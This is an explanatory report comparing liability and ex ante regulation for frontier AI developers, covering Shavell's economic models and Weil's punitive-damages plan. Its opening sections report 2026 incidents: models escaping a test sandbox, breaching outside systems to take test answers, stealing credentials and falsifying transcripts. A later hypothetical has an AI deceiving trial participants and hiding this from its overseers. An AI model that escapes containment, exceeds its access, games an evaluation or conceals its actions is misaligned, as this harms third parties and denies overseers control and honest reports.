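# Liability versus ex ante regulation as tools for governing AI risk

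## How lawsuits and safety rules control risk, and which now apply to AI

Governments control dangerous activities with two main legal tools, liability and ex ante regulation. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens, and injured people enforce it by suing. Ex ante regulation is the set of public rules, licences, audits and inspections that apply before any harm happens. Drug makers, oil companies and nuclear operators in the United States are subject to both. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about what role each should play in governing artificial intelligence, especially for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

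### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, without its usual safety filters. According to OpenAI (2026), the test machines had no direct internet access, only an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then looked for the test's solutions, and took them from Hugging Face's production database after getting in with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

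Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

The news led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three more cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). These models did not have to break out, because Anthropic and its testing contractor had mistakenly left the machines connected to the internet while telling the models that they had no connection. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. Another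 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then stole. A third broke into a company's web application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

There are no reports of physical injury. The victims lost control of data and credentials, and had to investigate and repair their systems. A court could order the developers to pay for this harm, but only after a victim sues and proves its case. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on the investigation, and Anthropic's victims could hardly have sued over intrusions they did not know about. State attorneys general can also go to court. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Making companies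 liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

A regulator with the right powers could have required sealed test environments in advance, inspected them, and fined OpenAI or halted its tests after a failure. California's officials had much weaker powers. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

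The fourth category makes that conclusion less certain. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception, and some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence. OpenAI reported the incident to European regulators, but did not report an earlier one, in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

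Criminal law may also apply. LawAI sees an arguable case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, but prosecutors would face hard questions about intent because nobody at either company told a model to attack an outsider.

### How a tort claim works

Tort law lets people who are wrongfully injured sue for damages. Judges in each of the fifty states have made most of it, case by case. It applies to new technologies without a new statute, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that it already covers AI developers. The most general claim is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that duty, breach, causation and damages are each "more likely than not".

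Duty means that the law required the defendant to be careful towards people like the plaintiff. Everyone owes this duty to people they could foreseeably injure or whose property they could foreseeably damage. The law gives weaker protection against purely financial loss, which could be a serious obstacle for a company in Hugging Face's position, whose losses would be mostly staff time and repair costs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that courts should widen the duty so that victims can recover economic losses when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

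Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. To assess it, judges and juries consider expert evidence, what other firms in the industry do, and safety statutes. In many states, breaking a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred establishes breach, a doctrine called negligence per se. A plaintiff suing Anthropic could cite the company's own report, which lists precautions that might have prevented the intrusions, such as checking every internet path before a test and watching the logs in real time. OpenAI would have a better defence because it had isolated its test, and the models got out through a flaw that was unknown at the time. The plaintiff would have to show that a careful company testing models' hacking skills would have expected them to find such a flaw. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had published a hypothetical case in which a computer worm written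 by a model under test escapes the test environment and spreads. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable, and their article is some evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result. OpenAI resolved much of this question by tracing the attack to its own models, but most victims will have no such help. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model. The chain from developer to injury may also include several other firms, such as one that adapted the model and another that hosted it.

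Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered a loss. The court awards compensatory damages to make up for it, and for outrageous conduct it may add punitive damages to punish or deter. If a model escapes but harms nobody, nobody can claim damages, however careless its developer was.

Breach is usually the hardest element for a plaintiff to prove, because the defendant holds nearly all the evidence. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, gives the plaintiff some of it. Courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may find fault without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan would let plaintiffs use the same kind of inference to reach a jury when a model does something closely resembling a crime.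 Few cases reach a jury, since the parties settle the great majority of viable claims before judgment.

Under negligence law, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable, but one who took reasonable care is not. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. For example, a firm that stores explosives in a town must pay for the damage if they go off. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, and they consider how large the danger is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Products liability makes sellers liable for harm from defective products. A customer scalded when the handle of a new kettle snaps can sue the manufacturer without finding out who in the factory made the mistake. In many states, claims about a product's design depend on whether the maker acted reasonably, so they are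 close to negligence claims even though lawyers often call products liability strict.

It is uncertain how far either doctrine applies to AI. After the OpenAI incident, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argued for applying the strict liability rule that governs explosives to advanced AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so if they see AI as socially useful. Escapes during testing are probably the strongest case for strict liability, because courts usually refuse to apply it to dangerous objects that the maker has handed over to others, and OpenAI had not released its prototype. That also weakens a products liability claim, because the company had not sold it.

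### How a regulator works

A regulator deals with firms directly and can act before anyone is harmed. The legislature gives an agency its powers by statute, and the agency fills in the detail by making rules. In the United States, it normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a binding rule. A prescriptive rule names the precaution a firm must take, for example that machines used for hacking tests must have no route to the internet. A performance standard states only the required result, for example that no model may reach an outside system during a test, and lets the firm choose the means. A management-based rule requires the firm to write, follow and document its own safety plan.

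Some agencies also require permission in advance. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, and under a licensing regime for AI, developers would likewise need permission before building or releasing especially dangerous systems. Agencies use their own staff or independent auditors to inspect whether firms do what they claim. If a firm does not, the agency can impose or seek penalties such as a fine, an order to stop, or the loss of a licence.

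Fines are part of regulation and damages are part of liability, although a company pays both after something has gone wrong. The government collects fines to punish companies for breaking rules, even if nobody was hurt. Damages go to the people harmed, and a company can owe them without having broken any rule. For example, a developer that files an incident report three weeks late risks a fine, but the delay alone gives no one a claim for damages.

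### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

Ordinary negligence law applies to every developer in the United States. Congress has considered bills and passed narrower laws, but it has not passed a general safety statute for frontier models. Whether software counts as a product remains unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical object. In 2025, however, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

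The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

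New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file to operate in the state. The statement covers ownership and contacts, not the model's safety, so this is registration rather than a licence.

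Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. California may adopt stricter rules. After the escapes, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to study a mandatory "kill switch" and wider incident reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Lawmakers have drafted bills, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra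 in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, but the proposals are not yet law.

For now, the fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under these laws. Damages have no such fixed limit, but they depend on a victim being able to prove a claim. The New York act gives victims no new right to sue and leaves their existing rights unchanged.

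Almost nobody proposes to rely on liability or regulation alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to choose, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best foundation for tort claims against developers, but also considers advance regulation urgent. The dispute is over which of the two should be the main way to control the risk from AI.

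## The economic theory of choosing between liability and regulation

Economists compare liability and regulation by asking which prevents more harm for what it costs. The best-known framework, from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), names four factors that determine which tool works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

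### Shavell's four determinants

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works well when the firm knows more about the danger than a regulator could. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No agency could know how likely that tree was to fall on that garage. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are worth taking. This is easy when the danger is obvious, as with speeding near a school. A regulator may even know more than the firm when assessing the risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

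A firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If a dam's owner is worth $10 million, a flood that does $1 billion of damage costs the owner no more than one that does $10 million. A regulator can refuse to let the dam open until the owner has made it safe. Regulation therefore has the advantage when the possible harm is large compared with the firm's assets.

Regulation also works better than liability when victims are unlikely to sue. Someone with lung cancer may be unable to tell whether it came from work, medical X-rays or natural causes. Other harms appear only after many years, or are so small for each victim that no one would gain from going to court.

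Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors spend much of their time on firms that would never have hurt anyone. Each lawsuit is expensive, however. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cited estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Shavell thought these factors help explain why governments leave everyday accidents mainly to the courts but regulate serious threats to health and the environment. He added that they don't explain this pattern perfectly, partly because interest groups also influence the law.

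### When a firm cannot pay

Shavell's model starts with a firm that spends x on care. An accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as the firm spends more. Society bears the cost of care and the expected harm, so the ideal level of care makes their total as small as possible:

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, if victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the firm bears exactly these two costs and chooses the ideal level of care. But suppose that the firm's assets, y, are smaller than h, and that victims sue with probability q. The firm then minimises a smaller total:

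x + q·p(x)·y

A firm governed only by liability ignores any harm beyond its assets and any harm for which nobody sues, so it spends too little on care. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay the full damages it owes "judgment-proof".

For example, suppose that an AI developer has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, and that a $50 million precaution would halve this chance. The precaution would reduce the expected loss from $200 million a year to $100 million, so it is worth twice its cost to society. If victims always sue but the developer has only $40 billion, its expected costs are as follows.

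| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.2% × $40 billion = $80 million | $50 million + 0.1% × $40 billion = $90 million |
| Negligence | 0.2% × $40 billion = $80 million | $50 million |

The developer skips the precaution under strict liability but takes it under negligence. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer 0.1 per cent of its assets, so it is worth its $50 million cost only if the developer has more than $50 billion. Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages, so the precaution saves it 0.2 per cent of its assets and is worth taking if the developer has more than $25 billion. Shavell (1986) proved in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that negligence has this advantage more generally, because care removes a firm's whole liability instead of only making an accident less likely.

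The advantage can disappear, depending on how courts treat causation. In this example, half of a careless developer's accidents would have happened even with the precaution. If the developer can avoid paying for those, the precaution again saves it only 0.1 per cent of its assets, and the threshold returns to $50 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan showed in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that, under this causation rule, negligence may work better than strict liability on judgment-proof firms, just as well, or worse. The result depends on whether the precaution makes accidents rarer or less harmful, and on whether paying for it uses up money that would otherwise go to victims.

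Negligence also lets too many firms into a dangerous business. A careful developer still imposes an expected loss of $100 million a year on other people and pays none of it. Suppose its business is worth $120 million a year before the cost of the precaution. The precaution and the remaining risk together cost society $150 million, so the business does more harm than good. Under negligence the developer pays only the $50 million for the precaution and carries on. Strict liability would stop it if it could pay in full, but with assets of $60 billion its expected costs would be only $110 million, and it would still carry on. A rule requiring the precaution has the same weakness as negligence, since it does not charge the developer for the remaining risk.

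A rule can, however, get much poorer firms to take the precaution. If inspectors check every developer, a fine of just over $50 million makes the precaution cheaper than the fine. A developer with $1 billion would then take the precaution, though it would not do so under either form of liability.

Governments could instead require developers to buy insurance. Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a firm with $30,000 faces a possible liability of $100,000, so 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the firm would never have to bear. If the law required full cover for the $100 billion loss, a fair premium under strict liability would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the developer would gain by spending the $50 million on the precaution. But this works only if the insurer can see whether the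 developer has taken the precaution. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way, and the developer may take less care than before because its own assets are no longer at risk. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with nuclear accident insurance that spends less on operator training, which its insurer cannot easily monitor.

### Defendants who are never sued

A firm with plenty of money can still escape liability if nobody traces the harm to it. *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers, 1983) was one of the first analyses of how this weakens deterrence. In the example, if victims succeed in suing only half the time, the assets the developer needs before it will take the precaution double to $100 billion under strict liability and $50 billion under negligence. If victims succeed less often than that, strict liability does not persuade even a developer that could pay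 for all the harm.

Summers and Shavell treated escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as much the same problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguished between them. A developer with $40 billion can pay in full for a $1 billion accident, and its limited assets matter only when the harm exceeds $40 billion. A developer that victims can trace only half the time expects to pay half of what it owes for accidents of every size.

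Courts can raise damages to make up for harms that go uncompensated. If only one victim in four wins compensation, setting damages at four times the harm restores the right incentive. This does not help when the firm cannot pay the higher damages, so the law professor Gabriel Weil would add punitive damages in smaller AI cases, where developers can afford them.

### One rule for many different firms

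In the example, the regulator knows the precaution is worth taking. In practice firms differ, and a single rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Suppose a regulator requires the $50 million precaution from every developer. One developer makes less capable models, whose worst accident would do only $10 billion of harm. Halving the risk of that accident is worth $10 million a year, so the rule wastes $40 million. Another developer could cause a $300 billion loss. It might be worth spending a further $150 million to remove the remaining 0.1 per cent risk, since this would prevent an expected loss of $300 million, but the rule does not require it. Differences in cost cause the same problem. A third developer that had to rebuild its data centre for $120 million to comply would spend more than the $100 million the precaution is worth.

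In his 1983 paper, Shavell showed why it can be best to combine a modest rule with liability. In his numerical example, each of many firms could cause an accident doing between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only that the average is $55,000. Ideal spending on care runs from about $69 for the least dangerous firm to about $92 for the most dangerous. If the regulator acts alone, the best it can do is require every firm to spend $86.12, the right amount for an average firm. Liability alone makes more dangerous firms spend more, at least until the harm exceeds their assets, but every firm spends too little. Shavell compared the options for three combinations of firms' assets and the chance that they would be sued.

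| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best minimum if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, using both tools is better than using either alone. If the regulator acts alone and lowers its minimum, every firm cuts its spending. If liability also applies, only the less dangerous firms cut their spending, and many of them were spending too much. The more dangerous firms keep spending more than the minimum because they expect to pay for any harm. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the minimum, so it adds nothing.

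De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) pointed out in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that a low minimum can also make negligence work for firms that would otherwise ignore it. Suppose the AI developer has $20 billion. Without the precaution its expected liability is $40 million, so it will not spend $50 million to avoid being negligent. Now suppose $20 million of the $50 million pays for better monitoring, which on its own reduces the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.16 per cent. If a regulator requires only the monitoring, the developer still faces $32 million in expected liability. It can remove all of this by spending the other $30 million, so it now takes the full $50 million precaution, although the regulator required only $20 million of it. In this example the method fails if the developer can avoid paying for accidents that care would not have prevented. Even then, it can work for precautions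 that make accidents less harmful as well as rarer.

Combining the two tools may also help when money cannot fully make up for the harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* extends the argument to death and serious injury where potential victims can change their exposure to the danger.

### When courts make mistakes

Negligence gives firms the right incentive only if they know what courts will expect of them. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that uncertainty about this makes negligence inefficient, because firms may do too little or too much, and that regulation can correct the problem. Suppose a developer that could pay for the whole $100 billion loss thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of losing in court whatever it does. The $50 million precaution then saves it only 40 per cent of $100 million,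 or $40 million, so it will not take the precaution. Now suppose that the developer has taken the precaution, and that another $30 million of safety paperwork would cut its chance of losing from 40 to 5 per cent. The paperwork would save it $35 million in expected damages without making anyone safer.

In Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's model, firms take too little care when they are very uncertain about what courts will require, and too much when they are slightly uncertain. The working-paper version (1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that firms could not predict what courts would require. A regulatory minimum helps when firms are taking too little care, but makes matters worse when they are already taking too much. Where it helps, the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability still pushes firms above the minimum. Ewerhart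 and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, described the result as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

Mistakes by courts can also drive away useful firms. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) considers products that are worth more to society than to the firms that make them, such as a drug whose maker cannot charge for all of its benefits. If courts sometimes hold safe firms liable, some of those firms will not enter the market. A regulator can help by assessing firms beforehand and reducing the damages owed by those that appear safe. But regulators also make mistakes, so some dangerous firms will get the same protection.

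Schwartzstein and Shleifer would therefore grant a complete safe harbour, meaning full protection from lawsuits, only when the product is worth having even if dangerous firms take no precautions. They thought vaccines and drugs might meet this condition but aircraft maintenance would not. For activities that fail it, they would reduce the damages firms pay but not remove them, to keep out some of the dangerous firms that the regulator has wrongly cleared. Their case for regulation depends on courts making mistakes, firms receiving less than the full value of what they produce, and the government being unable to subsidise them.

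### The cost of enforcement

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explained why negligence can be cheaper to enforce than regulation. He imagined a restaurant where a $2,000 sprinkler system would cut the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4 to 1 per cent. Inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers would cost $500 each. With a $100,000 fine, a 2 per cent chance of inspection is enough to persuade the owner to spend the $2,000, and random inspections at that rate cost an average of $10 per restaurant.

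Under negligence, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. Without sprinklers, an owner has a 4 per cent chance of having to pay $100,000, and this risk leads owners to install them. Fires then happen only 1 per cent of the time, so courts rarely need to check, and the average cost of checking is $5.

Negligence's $5 saving over random inspections depends on Shavell's assumption that a court can check as cheaply as an inspector. If every fire leads to a lawsuit, random inspections become cheaper than negligence once a court's inquiry costs more than $1,000, and most lawsuits cost far more than that. Negligence remains cheaper than inspecting everyone until the court's inquiry costs $50,000.

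Shavell also concluded that regulators should require a limited list of precautions and leave the rest to the courts. A fire code may not cover paper decorations that hang too close to a halogen lamp, but a court can consider them after a fire. He therefore opposed a compliance defence, which would protect firms from liability if they obeyed the regulations. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes allow this defence. Shavell had no need to protect safe firms from mistaken rulings, because the courts in his model never make mistakes.

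### Applying the theory to AI

Developers can study their own models, training methods and test results, which favours liability. But they do not always know what their models are doing. Anthropic, for example, learned of its models' intrusions only by searching old test runs. Officials may also know more than developers about some dangers, such as the plans of hostile states.

Shavell extended his 1983 model to include a danger that the regulator understands and firms do not. In one version of his numerical example, the best minimum standard of care is $70 when firms estimate the danger correctly and $81 when they underestimate it. It is zero when they overestimate the danger, because they already take more than enough care. The model assumes that the regulator knows the true danger, so it does not cover a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened, where neither regulators nor developers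 know it.

Developers' limited ability to pay favours regulation for the largest accidents, as it does for oil spills and nuclear accidents. A large developer could probably pay for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. But a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers might have far less than the $25 billion that negligence requires in the example. If an accident killed most of the people who could sue, liability would have almost no effect on the developer's decisions.

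The chance of a lawsuit varies with the type of harm. Victims are unlikely to sue over intrusions they do not notice, like those by Anthropic's models, and this favours regulation. After a major disaster, such as a power grid failure, investigators would look hard for the cause, but the developer might be unable to pay the damages.

The cost of inspection matters less for frontier AI than for restaurants because there are few developers to inspect. In the example, the precaution is worth $50 million more than it costs, so checking each developer makes sense if it costs less than $50 million a year. The penalties would also have to be large enough to make developers comply, and a single $1 million fine under SB 53 would not persuade a developer to spend $50 million.

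All these comparisons depend on a probability that nobody can yet measure. If the yearly chance of the $100 billion loss were 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, halving it would be worth only $10 million a year, and a rule requiring the precaution would waste $40 million a year. If the chance were 2 per cent, halving it would be worth $1 billion a year. Under strict liability, any developer with more than $5 billion would then take the precaution, provided it knew how large the risk was.

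## The case for making liability the main instrument

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law Center, has made the fullest case for relying mainly on lawsuits. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil agreed with them that existing tort law would not deter the largest AI disasters. He argued that legislatures and courts should therefore change tort law, with regulation filling the remaining gaps.

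### Charging developers for the risk they create

A developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, but other people bear much of the risk, which economists call an externality. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Weil imagined a release with a 50 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. The company would expect to profit from the release even though the expected harm to other people is larger.

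Governments often deal with externalities by taxing them. Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, thinks a tax suits climate change but not AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government knows what to tax, while a flood victim could never show whose emissions caused the flood. With AI, a victim can often trace the harm to a particular model, but nobody can measure in advance how much danger each model adds. A tax on computing power would charge careful and careless developers the same rate. If officials could measure each model's danger before release, they could decide whether to allow it.

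Weil's strongest argument is that liability encourages developers to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. A regulator can require known safety practices, but no one knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. The best precaution might be a new training method, or a six-month delay until researchers have better tools for examining how a model works. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to search for such a method or to wait for those tools, which it would not have if it only had to follow rules.

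Weil thinks negligence has the same weakness as rules, because courts ask a narrow question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, not whether they should have built the model at all.

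In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil argues that liability can work while experts disagree about the risk. Legislators need some agreement before they impose costly rules, but a court only has to value an injury that has already happened. This is true of compensatory damages, but the rest of Weil's plan requires somebody to estimate the size of a catastrophe that has not happened. He replies that regulators need the same estimate, earlier and with less information, and must also know which precautions would help.

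### Weil's three changes to the law

Weil's plan combines strict liability, a new use of punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He was still presenting it in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Under the first change, courts or legislatures would treat the training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, so strict liability would apply. Weil considers this a modest extension of existing law but thinks courts are unlikely to make it without persuasion. He also helped design a narrower bill, Rhode Island's SB 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any firm that modified the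 model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Strict liability does little to deter harms larger than a company can pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Weil therefore proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages based on the harm the developer risked but did not cause.

Finally, before releasing a dangerous model, developers would need insurance or enough capital to cover the worst harm a regulator estimates it could do. The required amount would rise with the model's capabilities. Weil prefers this to a licence because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. The requirement would also restrain developers who do not believe in the danger, since they would have to convince a more cautious insurer. Weil would not cap what developers owe, whereas the Price-Anderson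 Act caps what nuclear operators owe.

In the AXRP interview, Weil said that the largest insurance policies tend to be around $10 billion. Above the limit insurers will cover, the plan depends on punitive damages. California and New York are among the states that generally forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay these awards itself unless the legislature changed the rule.

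### The clinical trial

Weil illustrates the plan with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.

The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal. It did limited harm this time, but the developer could not have been sure of that before release. Suppose the jury finds that the release carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the victims, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

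A $2 billion award for a release that creates $2 billion in expected harm makes the developer bear the full risk only if a near miss and a successful lawsuit were certain. If only one such release in ten leads to both, the developer pays an average of $200 million per release, a tenth of the risk it creates. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the developer bear the full risk.

| Chance of a near miss | Average cost of a $2 billion award | Award needed to charge the full $2 billion | Needed award per victim |
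|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion | $2 billion |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay a $20 billion award out of a year's profit, but a developer with $10 billion could not pay it. The award would also be twice the largest insurance policy that Weil thought was available. Almost no company could pay an award of $200 billion.

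Weil's formula gives the right answer if courts apply it as he first defines it. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets each plaintiff's punitive damages at

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss of $100,000, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of the catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophe risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average for all the compensable harms, so the fraction is 1 when those harms are all of the same kind, as in the clinical trial.

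If the chance of a near miss is one in ten, the expected compensable harm is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million. Each plaintiff then receives $200 million ($2 billion × $100,000 / $1 million), and the total is $20 billion, which is correct. But Weil then describes estimating CT as finding out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That figure is $10 million, which brings the total back down to $2 billion.

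The choice also affects what developers do. If courts use the actual harm, a developer that makes near misses ten times rarer, without making a catastrophe any less likely, cuts its expected punitive damages from $200 million to $20 million. If courts use the expected harm, each award becomes ten times larger, so the developer saves nothing as long as it can pay. Weil worries about developers that remove the warning signs without reducing the danger, so his plan requires courts to use the expected harm.

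Estimating N is harder. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test how likely it is to be capable of each and how likely to act on that capability. The jury would decide what a reasonable developer should have estimated at the time of release. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that would raise damages for each item met on a checklist of danger signs. Weil thinks this would measure the risk poorly and still leave juries with much to decide.

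A developer with limited assets can pay too little even if juries are roughly right on average, which Weil argues is all they need to be. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, but half of juries award $10 billion and half award $30 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets pays $10 billion in the first case and all $20 billion in the second, an average of $15 billion.

### The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages

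Even the smaller award would face serious legal obstacles. State law generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which a plaintiff could rarely prove against a developer that had tested its model. A state legislature could remove that requirement, but not the limits on punitive damages that the Supreme Court has found in the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

Punitive damages of $2 billion would be 200 times the $10 million in compensation. *BMW v. Gore* (1996) concerned a man who was sold a repainted car as new. The Supreme Court struck down his punitive award of $2 million, which was 500 times his $4,000 loss. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation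 and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At nine to one, the clinical trial victims could receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion in Weil's calculation.

The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed higher ratios of punitive to compensatory damages by counting harm that nearly happened. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. By that measure, $2 billion in punitive damages looks small if the potential harm was a $1 trillion catastrophe.

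*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes this argument much harder to use. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, although they may consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. It added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. In Weil's example, nearly all of the $1 trillion loss would fall on people other than the 100 participants.

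Weil argues that a statute would help by warning developers what they might owe, since fair notice is one of the reasons for the Court's limits on punitive damages. But notice does not solve the problem in *Philip Morris*, because Weil's punitive damages are designed to charge developers for endangering people outside the lawsuit. Unless the Court changes its approach, near-miss damages on the scale he needs would probably not survive an appeal.

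### Strict liability or negligence

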